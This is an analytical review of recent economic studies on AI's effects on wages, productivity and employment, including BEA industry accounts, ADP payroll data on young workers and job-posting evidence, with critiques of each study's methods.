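Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, builds an index by counting articles in major US, British and European news outlets that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. The index rose after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The analysis uses monthly US data from January 2016 to April 2025.

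The same event can be both good news about productivity and a source of worry. Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, therefore removes the part of the uncertainty index that moves with general news about AI and the economy. That news explains 99 percent of the index, so only 1 percent is left to measure the effect of uncertainty. In a summary from August 2026, Reyes also keeps this remainder only in months with a dated AI event, such as a major model release or a new regulation.

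After a typical shock of this kind, average hourly earnings fall by about 0.1 percent and stay lower, and hours worked fall by nearly 0.2 percent and recover after about ten months. Employment and industrial production barely change. Reyes suggests that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position even if nobody has lost a job yet. Companies that have spent money on hiring and training may also prefer to cut hours before staff.

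The wage result depends heavily on which part of the coverage counts as uncertainty. In the full paper, Reyes also tries a simpler instrument, which marks the months when the index was in its top 5 percent, only about six of the 112. With this instrument, the effect on wages stays close to zero and share prices rise by about 0.6 percent. With the instrument from the August summary, share prices fall by about 0.3 percent. So the direction of the effect on share prices also depends on how Reyes separates worry from optimism.

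AI uncertainty rose sharply from late 2022, while inflation came down and wage growth slowed. Reyes measures hourly earnings in current dollars but leaves inflation and interest rates out of the model, so some of the fall in wages that the model attributes to AI uncertainty could be due to falling inflation.

*Do AI Expectations Reduce Unemployment in the United States?* (Akyildirim, Bekci and Gozgor, 2026) adds a measure of press attention to AI to a Phillips curve, an equation that links unemployment and inflation. In monthly data from 2000 to 2025, more attention to AI went with lower unemployment. The relationship was U-shaped, so the drop in unemployment got smaller as attention grew. It weakened after the pandemic began.

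This result is a correlation and does not isolate unexpected changes in AI news. Press attention to AI was highest after ChatGPT's release, when US unemployment stayed below 5 percent, compared with 10 percent in late 2009. Any topic that newspapers took up in the 2020s would therefore tend to be associated with low unemployment. The relationship has also been weaker since the pandemic, which casts doubt on it because those years have the most AI news.

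The two studies give opposite impressions of how AI news affects workers, but they probably draw on much the same coverage if 99 percent of the variation in AI uncertainty is general AI news. Akyildirim and colleagues link nearly all of it to lower unemployment, while Reyes links the small remainder to lower pay and shorter hours. Both could be right, since good news about AI might create jobs while worries about it weaken workers' bargaining position. It is also possible that neither study measures the effect of AI.

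### From old patents to language models

The patent studies are the most careful attempts so far to estimate AI's effect from national data alone. Their estimates would apply to today's language models only if several conditions held, most of which seem doubtful.

To measure AI's effects, the shocks would have to be about AI. AI's share of US patents grew faster from the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and American courts were making software easier to patent. A model with 12 months of past values removes a steady trend, but it may not remove a change in growth like this one. Gazzani and Natoli subtract straight and curved trends from the index and report that their results hold. This makes the trend itself less of a concern, but it does less to rule out a legal or technological change that raised both software patents and productivity within a few years.

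Applying these results to language models also assumes that these models affect work as older AI did. In the US data, about half of the total AI score comes from planning and control systems and knowledge processing (software that stores facts and draws conclusions from them). Machine learning and natural language processing, the two categories closest to today's chatbots, supply about 12 percent. Software that schedules deliveries or controls a machine may have created more jobs than it displaced. That is weak evidence about language models, which can write reports, answer customers and write code, and so could replace different workers and create different new tasks.

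To show the effects of language models, patents would also have to track their spread. Patent data don't record use, and they miss methods that companies keep secret and AI advances that researchers publish without a patent. ChatGPT's launch changed what millions of people knew about AI, but it would appear in these series only if companies happened to file more AI patents at about that time.

Applying these estimates to language models also assumes similar timing. If the launch of ChatGPT had acted like a typical US patent shock, employment would have started to rise in late 2024, and TFP would peak in late 2027 or later. It is too early to estimate the launch's effects with a regression that looks five years ahead. If language models spread faster than earlier AI, the effects could come sooner, but the two countries' TFP paths differ, which leaves little basis for estimating how much sooner.

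The size of the shock may be the hardest problem. The estimates describe small surprises, and both models assume that a shock ten times as large has ten times the effect. Suppose a typical surprise raises employment by 0.2 percent and language models are equivalent to 100 such surprises. The models would predict a 20 percent rise in employment, but the United States doesn't have that many spare workers. At some point wages would have to rise instead, or firms would automate more of the work. A large shock could also displace workers faster than they can find new jobs, which small shocks would rarely do. The patent data contain no shock of that size, so they can't show where the effects would stop growing or change direction.

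## US industry accounts: sectors that use more AI

Patents record inventions, but most of the jobs AI might change are in firms that use AI without inventing it. The Census Bureau has asked businesses about their AI use since 2019, and the government records what each industry produces and which inputs it uses. Highfill and Samuels (2026) combine these data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Both work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts.

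The accounts have no line for AI, so they look for it indirectly, in figures for 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023. For each industry, the accounts split growth in output into parts:

output growth = capital's contribution + labor's contribution + purchased inputs' contribution + TFP growth

An input's contribution to output growth is its own growth multiplied by its share of the value of output. If a hotel chain uses 4 percent more labor, and labor is 30 percent of the value of its output, labor contributes 1.2 percentage points. TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of all recorded inputs, so it includes the effect of any input missing from the accounts. A law firm that drafts contracts with a free chatbot gets more work done with the same recorded inputs, and the extra output counts as TFP growth.

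### Which sectors count as high users

The measure of AI use comes from four Census surveys:

| Year | Period the question covered | Firms using AI | Firms that didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2016–2018 | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| 2021 | 2021 | 4.8% | Not an option |
| 2022 | 2020–2022 | 5.2% | 24.6% |
| 2023 | Previous two weeks | 4.4% | 14.4% |

A firm counts as using AI if it gives any positive answer, even if it only tested AI and then dropped it. Highfill and Samuels rank 19 sectors by this share and call the top quarter AI-intensive. In 2022 the five AI-intensive sectors were information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, management of companies, and education. They contain 11 of the 61 industries.

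The label is relative. In 2022 a sector reached the top quarter if only 7.1 percent of its firms reported using AI, so in a sector near the cutoff more than nine in ten firms did not report using it. Many firms also didn't know whether they used AI. If all of them did, the 2022 share of firms using AI would be about 30 percent instead of 5, and the sectors could rank quite differently.

The surveys also provide little information about chatbots. ChatGPT was available for only one month of the three years that the 2022 figure covers, and the examples of AI on the form were speech recognition, machine vision and machine learning. Reported use fell in 2023 as chatbots were spreading, most likely because the question now covered two weeks instead of three years. In the first months of 2026, the share of firms reporting AI use was between 17 and 20 percent, according to the Census Bureau's *Large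 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The sector ranking therefore dates from a time when far fewer firms used AI and the technology was different.

### Four averages and a subtraction

Highfill and Samuels use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Their equation is:

outcome(i,t) = industry(i) + year(t) + b × high use(i) × after(t) + error(i,t)

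Here *i* is an industry and *t* is a year. *High use* is 1 for the 11 industries in the top five sectors and 0 for the other 50, and *after* is 1 in 2022 and 2023. Most outcomes are growth rates, so the industry constant gives each industry its own normal growth rate. The year constant works as it does in the country panels.

Because the "after" period starts in the same year for every industry, b can be calculated from four averages. TFP growth in the high-use industries rose from 0.75 percent a year before 2022 to 2.01 percent afterwards, a gain of 1.26 points. In the other industries it fell from 0.47 to −0.41 percent, a loss of 0.88 points. The difference between these two changes, b, is 2.15 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6.

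| Average per year | High-use, 1998–2021 | High-use, 2022–2023 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–2023 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | +2.15 |
| Labor's contribution | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.76 |
| Purchased inputs' contribution | 1.26 | 1.63 | 0.13 | 2.14 | −1.65 |
| Capital's contribution | 1.29 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.46 |
| Output growth | 4.03 | 5.29 | 1.00 | 2.97 | −0.72 |

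The effect on labor's contribution is −0.76 points a year, with a standard error of 0.24. Highfill and Samuels conclude that AI "appears to be input saving, and productivity enhancing", though they call the results preliminary.

The estimate b measures AI's effect only if, without AI, growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The table gives reason to doubt this. Labor's contribution rose slightly in the high-use industries, and the estimate is negative only because it rose far more in the other 50, which include restaurants, hotels and airlines. Those businesses were still rehiring in 2022 after the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI. Across the whole economy, labor's contribution to growth rose from 0.51 points a year in 1997–2021 to 1.13 in 2021–2024, according to BEA (2026). The contribution of workers without a college degree rose from slightly negative to 0.35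 points.

Part of the labor result comes from the high-use industries themselves, where the contribution of college-educated workers fell from 0.75 to 0.68 points a year. That is a small change over two years, and it could also reflect the end of the pandemic boom in office hiring.

The rebound probably affects the TFP estimate too, since about two fifths of it comes from the decline in the other industries. The rest, a 1.26-point gain in the high-use industries, is large for a technology that so few firms reported using. Suppose AI-using firms produce 30 percent of output in those industries, well above their share of firms because they tend to be big. For AI to account for the whole gain, their TFP would have had to grow more than 4 points a year faster than before.

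The whole economy shows no such gain, as BEA estimates that its TFP grew 0.60 percent a year in 2021–2024, compared with 0.66 percent before. TFP grew faster than that economy-wide average in nine of the 11 high-use industries, but BEA does not claim that AI was the reason. Highfill and Samuels also give every industry the same weight, so film and music production counts as much as real estate. Equal weighting suits a study of how AI use and productivity are related, but it doesn't produce an estimate for the whole economy. Like any comparison between groups, the study also can't recover the missing intercept.

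A follow-up paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), has the same weakness. It finds that annual price growth rose about 2.3 points less after 2021 in high-use industries than in others. Price growth rose from 1.2 to 2.3 percent in high-use industries and from 2.2 to 5.6 percent elsewhere. The second group includes farms, oil producers and food manufacturers, and the period covers the worst inflation in decades.

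The follow-up's labor share result is stronger evidence, because this time the high-use industries changed by more than the comparison group did. Labor's share of the value of output in the high-use industries had been falling by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and in 2022 and 2023 it fell by 0.9 points a year. But there was no significant effect on the average level of the labor share, so the finding depends on two years of changes.

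### Swapping education for finance

In one alternative test, Highfill and Samuels rank the sectors by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, which picks out early adopters. Four of the top five sectors stay the same, and finance and insurance replaces education. The estimated TFP effect drops from 2.15 to 0.91 points, with a standard error of 0.99, and is no longer statistically significant. A rough 95 percent interval for the new estimate runs from −1.2 to 3.0, which includes both zero and the original estimate.

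The labor effect remains under the second definition of high use, at −0.86 points with a standard error of 0.25. But ten industries are in the high-use group under both definitions, and the comparison group still contains restaurants and hotels. If rehiring after the pandemic produced the first estimate, it would therefore produce the second as well.

The paper has 1,586 observations, but only 22 of them are high-use industries after 2021 (11 industries for two years). Those 22 aren't independent, because four of the 11 industries belong to the information sector, and a slump in advertising or a change in the tax treatment of software would affect several of them together. The standard errors allow for this by grouping industries into sectors, but standard errors calculated this way are usually too small when only five sectors are treated.

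Researchers could run a placebo test by attaching the "high use" label to each of the 11,628 possible sets of five sectors out of 19 and counting how often the subtraction gives a gap of at least 2.15 points. If many sets did, the original gap would be weak evidence of an AI effect.

The paper's main table also tests 38 outcomes. About two should look significant at the 5 percent level by chance, and 14 do. The pattern is probably not luck, but a single event such as the reopening of the economy could move most of these outcomes at once. Several also overlap, since total labor is the sum of college and non-college labor, and TFP is what remains of output after subtracting the inputs.

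High-use industries got less of their growth from computer hardware after 2021, which Highfill and Samuels call "a bit of a puzzle". Researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics measured AI by the tasks it could affect in each industry instead of by surveyed use. They found that the exposed industries became more capital intensive between 2021 and 2024.

In a third paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared early adopters' reasons for using AI, such as automating tasks, with what later happened in their industries. They found some links, most clearly to more intensive use of research and development, but often there was no clear connection. If AI were already saving enough labor to show up in industry accounts, one would expect a clearer connection.

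### The same industry in different states

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, also use difference-in-differences, on records covering nearly all US employers. They find that AI raises output, and that it raises employment where it needs people to work with it.

Their unit is an industry in a state. They measure exposure much as the 133-country panel does, by averaging occupation scores, but over the jobs that each industry had in each state before the pandemic. In simplified form:

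outcome(i,s,t) = cell(i,s) + industry(i,t) + state(s,t) + b × exposure(i,s) × after(t) + error(i,s,t)

Here i is an industry, s a state and t a year. The new term is industry(i,t), a separate constant for every industry in every year. If restaurants rehire across the country in 2022, this constant absorbs the rebound, which leaves a comparison between states within one industry. In an example from Makridis and Johnston's article in the online publication ProMarket, oil companies in Texas and Oklahoma employ programmers and bid writers in different proportions, so their exposure to AI differs.

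The working paper reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure raises output by 7 percent. The article puts the gain at about 10 percent by 2024, with 3.9 percent more jobs and a 4.8 percent higher wage bill, which implies that pay per job rose about 0.9 percent (1.048/1.039). The job gains come from tasks where AI needs human collaboration. Where AI can work alone, the estimates show no significant effect on employment and a slight fall in total wages.

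The article also estimates that workers receive only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Labor gets roughly 60 percent of output, so a 4.8 percent rise in labor income equals about 2.9 percent of output, while output rises by 10 percent. The claim that labor's share falls by five percentage points doesn't follow from these figures. They imply a fall from 60 percent to about 57 percent (60 × 1.048 / 1.10), or about three points.

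These results contradict the BEA paper less than the headlines suggest. If output rises 10 percent and jobs 3.9 percent, each unit of output needs about 5.5 percent fewer jobs, so these results also show labor saving. The BEA paper finds labor productivity growing 1.3 percentage points a year faster in high-use industries, though with weaker statistical support. The papers disagree about output. Johnston and Makridis find that it grew enough to require more workers in total, whereas the BEA paper finds that output growth sped up less in high-use industries than in the others.

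Makridis has since tested the difference with the two BEA economists, Highfill and Samuels. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* compares a Gallup survey of workers' AI use, by industry and state, with the Census survey of employers, by industry only. Output since 2020 grew faster where more workers told Gallup they used AI often. Employment gains there were also positive, but imprecisely estimated. The Census measure did not reproduce the output pattern. The choice of data therefore seems to account for much of the gap between the two readings, although the measures differ in both the kind of survey and the geographic detail, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

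This doesn't show which reading is right. The surveys date from 2025 and 2026, and the output figures run from 2016 to 2024, so growth may have come before AI use, since firms that were already growing had more money to spend on AI. The paper presents its estimates as descriptive.

Johnston and Makridis avoid that problem by using a measure of exposure fixed before the pandemic. But as in the country panels, the constants remove any effect AI had on an industry in all states alike, and customers that firms win from another state count as a gain.

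The estimated effect on output, 7 to 10 percent, also seems too large and too early to come from AI. The effects begin in 2021, and the paper attributes them to tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and early business products built on the language model GPT-3. But GitHub opened Copilot to the general public only in June 2022, and in 2021 fewer than 5 percent of firms in the Census survey said they used any AI. Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation, because it spread at the right time and suits many of the same jobs. Brookings lists it among the traits that tend to go along with AI exposure. Since an industry's mix of office jobs differs from state to state, the industry and state constants would not remove the effect of remote work.

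In *You're (not) Hired*, the Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker also uses industry-state cells but looks at workers aged 22 to 24. Tucker finds that their employment fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of cells over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The findings are compatible with those of Johnston and Makridis, since total jobs could have grown in exposed industries while employment of the youngest workers fell.

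It is harder to reconcile with the BEA paper, which reports that employment of workers under 25 rose relative to that of workers aged 25 to 44 in high-use industries. The underlying averages explain most of this. In 2022 and 2023, employment of the younger group grew about 1.8 percentage points a year faster than that of the older group in both high-use and other industries. The estimated effect comes from the years before, when high-use industries were shifting toward workers aged 25 to 44.

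### Thirteen years for computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels note that economists took about 13 years to agree on what computers had contributed. Part of the delay came from how the statistics were compiled. In 1996 BEA adopted a better way of measuring output when buyers shift toward goods that are getting cheaper, as computers were, and in 1999 it began to count software as investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also improved its computer data. But the technology had to change too, and the production and use of computers accelerated in the 1990s.

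The Federal Reserve (2026) describes a similar gap today between financial markets, which react strongly to AI news, and output and labor data, which show limited signs of a broad transformation. Thirteen years from 2022 would be 2035. The parallel is loose, though, because businesses had been buying computers for about three decades when Solow made the remark. It can also be used to explain away any weak result, since a technology that will never have large effects looks the same in its early years as one whose effects are slow to appear.

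Economists eventually agreed that making computers was the main source of TFP growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, and that making and buying them accounted for over a quarter of economic growth. There was little evidence that using computers raised TFP in other industries. According to BEA, makers of computers and electronics account for only about 1.5 percent of the economy but for more than a quarter of its TFP growth since 1997.

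Research on computers separated the industries that made them from the industries that used them. Highfill and Samuels do not attempt this for AI, because the companies that build it also sell many other things. Their high-use group includes software publishers and the industry that runs cloud computing, so part of the 2.15 points may come from selling AI. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) separate the development of new technology from the rest of production. They estimate that AI raises TFP in technology development and the use of intangible capital, such as software, in the rest of production. Highfill and Samuels want the statistical agencies to make the same separation in their data and to ask businesses the same questions about AI every year.

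## US payroll records compared by AI exposure

Industry accounts group a bank's tellers, programmers and security guards together, although AI could do much more of some of those jobs than of others. Payroll records list each worker's job title and age every month, so researchers can follow a group as narrow as programmers under 26. They use exposure scores to decide which jobs AI might affect. The 133-country panel averaged the same kind of score over whole countries.

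### How an exposure score works

Most AI exposure scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of around 830 occupations. It lists 20 to 30 tasks for an average occupation, according to Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo. Researchers rate how well AI could do each task, then average the ratings.

The most common exposure ratings come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate tasks and checked its ratings against people's. A task gets 1 if a language model on its own could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It gets 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

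A hypothetical office clerk has five tasks. Drafting letters and answering routine emails score 1 each, entering invoices scores 0.5, and greeting visitors and sorting paper files score 0. The clerk's exposure score is the average, 0.5. Some versions of the score give important tasks more weight. If greeting visitors counted five times as much as each of the other tasks, the clerk's score would drop to 0.28.

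*AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations. A high exposure score means that AI could speed up much of the work, but not necessarily that employers would want fewer people to do it. In the payroll data described below, customer service representatives and chief executives are both in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

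Other scores are based on records of how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches several million conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and works out how many concern each occupation. It also distinguishes automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Edlich and Slok point out that scores based on what AI could do tend to be higher because they ignore the cost of running it.

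The index sorts conversations by task and has no data on users' jobs, so a nurse who asks Claude to polish a cover letter adds to the score for editors. Edlich and Slok cite survey research that found chat logs overstate AI use for generic activities such as editing and programming.

### The fall among young workers

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Its main sample covers full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, or 3.5 to 5 million people a month. ADP has no job title for about 30 percent of workers, so the researchers fill in many of the gaps from the same worker's other months. They then rank occupations by the Eloundou score and divide them into five groups.

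Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths, it grew about 10 percent. The study's headline figure combines the two:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and anyone who took a job there instead of an exposed one counts twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent.

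Older workers in exposed occupations did much better, with employment of people aged 35 to 49 growing about 10 percent in the two most exposed fifths. Across all ages, employment grew about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth and 6 percent in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the absence of widespread job losses first among their six findings.

The difference in young people's employment between exposed and less exposed occupations came from hiring rather than from more frequent job losses. The rate at which workers left their employers fell after 2022 in both groups of occupations, and among young workers it fell at least as much in the exposed ones.

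Pay hardly changed. Among people who stayed with the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but it did so for workers of all ages. Starting pay for young new hires showed no clear relationship with exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs, so the data would not show cuts to them.

The most direct evidence for an effect of AI comes from a regression using the Anthropic index. When the regression includes automation, augmentation and total use together, only automation is associated with lower employment of young workers. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 percent less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the effect shrinks with age. There is no obvious reason why interest rates would reduce employment more in occupations where people hand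 tasks to Claude than in those where they work alongside it. But this regression does not control for education, a control that makes a large difference elsewhere in the study.

### Comparing workers within the same firm

The gap could also come from where young people work. If many young programmers work at software startups, and startups stopped hiring when borrowing became expensive, young programmers would fall behind even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compare occupations within the same firm:

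log employment(f,q,t) = firm-group(f,q) + firm-month(f,t) + γ(q,t)

Here f is a firm, q is one of the five exposure groups and t is a month. The firm-month constant absorbs anything that changes a firm's employment in all groups by the same percentage. What remains, γ, is how much each group grew or shrank relative to the least exposed group in the same firms since November 2022. (The researchers estimate this with a method that allows for groups with no workers.)

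Using this comparison, the November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported its headline figure, a 16 percent fall in employment of young workers in exposed occupations relative to others, after controlling for firm-level shocks. The August 2026 revision matches job titles to exposure scores better and fills in missing titles. In the new data, the fall within firms is about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and 11 percent for the next fifth.

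The new estimate for the most exposed fifth also depends on which firms are included. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, used only firms with many young workers and estimated a fall of about 11 percent. The same rule applied to the new data gives a fall of 5 percent, which is not statistically significant, even though the data run almost a year longer. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth is more stable, at about 12 percent. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the most exposed group to have fallen the most.

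The 19 percent in the latest version is the simple gap without firm controls, so it is not an increase from 16 percent. The simple gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasize this gap because it requires no modeling choices. That is reasonable for description, but the estimate with more controls is the better guide to AI's effect, and it has become smaller and less certain.

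### Job postings peaked before ChatGPT

The main objection comes from two economists at Google, which has an interest in showing that AI isn't destroying jobs. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analyzed 238 million US job postings using the same exposure scores. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

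They also find the speed of the fall implausible. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and OpenAI launched a version with data protection for businesses that August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of large firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

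Iscenko and Curto Millet explain the age pattern with arithmetic. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires and fires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The group aged 26 to 30 stays the same size, because it gains the 25-year-olds and loses the 30-year-olds. A hiring slowdown with any cause will therefore appear in the data as a fall in employment concentrated among the young.

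Their data on job postings support this, since postings for junior and senior jobs in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and junior postings stabilized sooner. If firms were using AI mainly to replace beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones.

By the same arithmetic, a single lasting cut in hiring can widen the gap steadily for almost four years. This weakens the argument of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who stress that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Suppose an occupation hires 21 percent fewer 22-year-olds from November 2022 onward, and nobody joins or leaves at other ages. Each year, a normal-sized cohort turns 26 and a smaller one turns 22. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds would be 14 percent lower by July 2025 and 19 percent lower by June 2026, close to the 15 and 19 percent in the payroll data.

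This calculation is rough, since many people start their first job at 23 or 24, but it provides a test. If hiring was cut only once, the gap among the youngest workers should stop growing about four years later, in late 2026 or 2027, and the shortage should move on to workers aged 26 to 30. If the gap among the youngest keeps growing at the same pace after that, hiring must still be getting worse.

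The widening is evidence against a temporary cause such as high interest rates, because a gap with that cause should have begun to close after the rate cuts.

### Controls for interest rates, remote work and education

One rival explanation, from Iscenko and Curto Millet, is that exposed jobs are concentrated in industries that are sensitive to interest rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, tests this explanation using estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. It finds that the more exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little exposure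 to AI.

The August revision adds such measures to a regression of employment growth on exposure. The figures below are for workers aged 22 to 25 and compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

| Control added | Employment growth, most exposed minus least exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | 4 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | 4 points |
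| Working from home | −15 points | 5 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points | 5 points |
| All three | −8 points | 6 points |

Controlling for interest rates makes no difference, but the test is weaker than it looks. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures industries that produce goods. It also covers workers of all ages, though young people may be more vulnerable when hiring stops. So the test shows that office jobs were not unusually sensitive to interest rates in the past, but 2022 was different because many firms with these jobs had just hired far more people than usual.

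Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied online professional profiles and job postings, and found that remote work explains most of the link between AI exposure and the decline in junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on the ADP data, AI exposure kept its effect and remote work did not. The difference must come largely from the data, so it is hard to say which result holds for the country as a whole.

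Controlling for college degrees halves the gap, from −18 to −9. The control may remove part of AI's own effect, because generative AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. Or it may correctly remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. It is hard to tell which from the data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

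A longer sample that starts in 2018 raises another doubt. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and then lost about 30. They lost 13 of those 30 points by ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at about 0.45 points a month, and the other 17 after it, at about 0.4 points a month, so the decline didn't speed up after the release.

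Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal after the pandemic should have stopped at the old level instead of continuing for more than three years. I find this a convincing argument that the pandemic boom was not the only cause, but it doesn't rule out a lasting cut in hiring that began in 2022.

The timing seems to fit an AI explanation better when the comparison is within firms. In the February 2026 reply, the fall became noticeable only in 2024, when models were much better and more firms used them. The reply concludes that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. It is plausible that higher interest rates and overstaffing cut hiring in 2022 and that AI kept it low from 2024, but the evidence doesn't confirm this.

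### How far the ADP sample represents the country

The firms in the sample all survived for more than five years, and few have under ten employees. Employment in the sample grew 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, twice as fast as US payrolls. The sample also overrepresents exposed jobs. In 2022, 66 percent of women aged 22 to 25 in the sample were in the two most exposed fifths, compared with 38 percent in the government's Current Population Survey (CPS).

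The American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, shows a smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, with a 95 percent interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The same comparison in the ADP data gives a gap of 13.2 points.

The two sources give similar results for white-collar industries. In professional services, information and finance, the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, where young people's employment grew 24 points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones in the survey, but 7 points less in the ADP data. Part of this difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 responses. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey is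 4.7 points instead of 2.2.

Something did happen to young people in exposed office jobs, and the Census Bureau records that Tucker analyzed support this. But the 19 percent gap probably doesn't apply to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that young workers missing from these firms may have found jobs at firms outside the sample.

### National surveys give mixed answers

Studies that use national surveys mostly find little effect of AI on jobs. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research brief by Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal, divides workers into fifths by AI exposure and tracks their unemployment in the CPS. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed. This suggests general weakness in the labor market rather than job losses from AI.

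The comparison covers all ages, so it could easily fail to show a problem among the youngest. It also misses some of the people most likely to be affected. The CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job has no exposure score.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds instead that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations that are more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations took longer to find new jobs, which fits the slow hiring in the ADP data, but they did not lose jobs at a faster rate. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the SIEPR brief uses exposure scores published in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and these may rank occupations differently from scores designed for language models.

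The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, published its latest analysis on October 14, 2026. It found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. The mix of occupations also hadn't clearly shifted in line with AI's arrival. The Budget Lab uses the CPS, and a separate study by its researchers that adjusts for differences between exposed and other occupations also found no connection, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

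These results are good evidence against large effects on employment as a whole, but weak evidence about young workers. According to Brookings, the CPS has too few respondents to split narrow age groups by exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried this with the CPS and found mostly noise.

Recent graduates provide a more direct test. Their unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to the SIEPR brief. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were entering the labor market and AI was more widely used than in any earlier summer. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump from earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. This remained true after Fairlie and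 Wu counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that employment rates of young adults have lagged behind those of other workers at every level of education. If young people without degrees, who mostly work in less exposed jobs, are lagging too, something other than AI must be causing part of the gap.

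### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs?

Apollo's paper finds the opposite of the payroll study. Edlich and Slok measure AI exposure by recorded use of Claude and apply difference-in-differences to 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, treating those that score 0.5 or more as the affected group. They find that real wage growth in these occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, while employment didn't change. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by paying less rather than by cutting staff.

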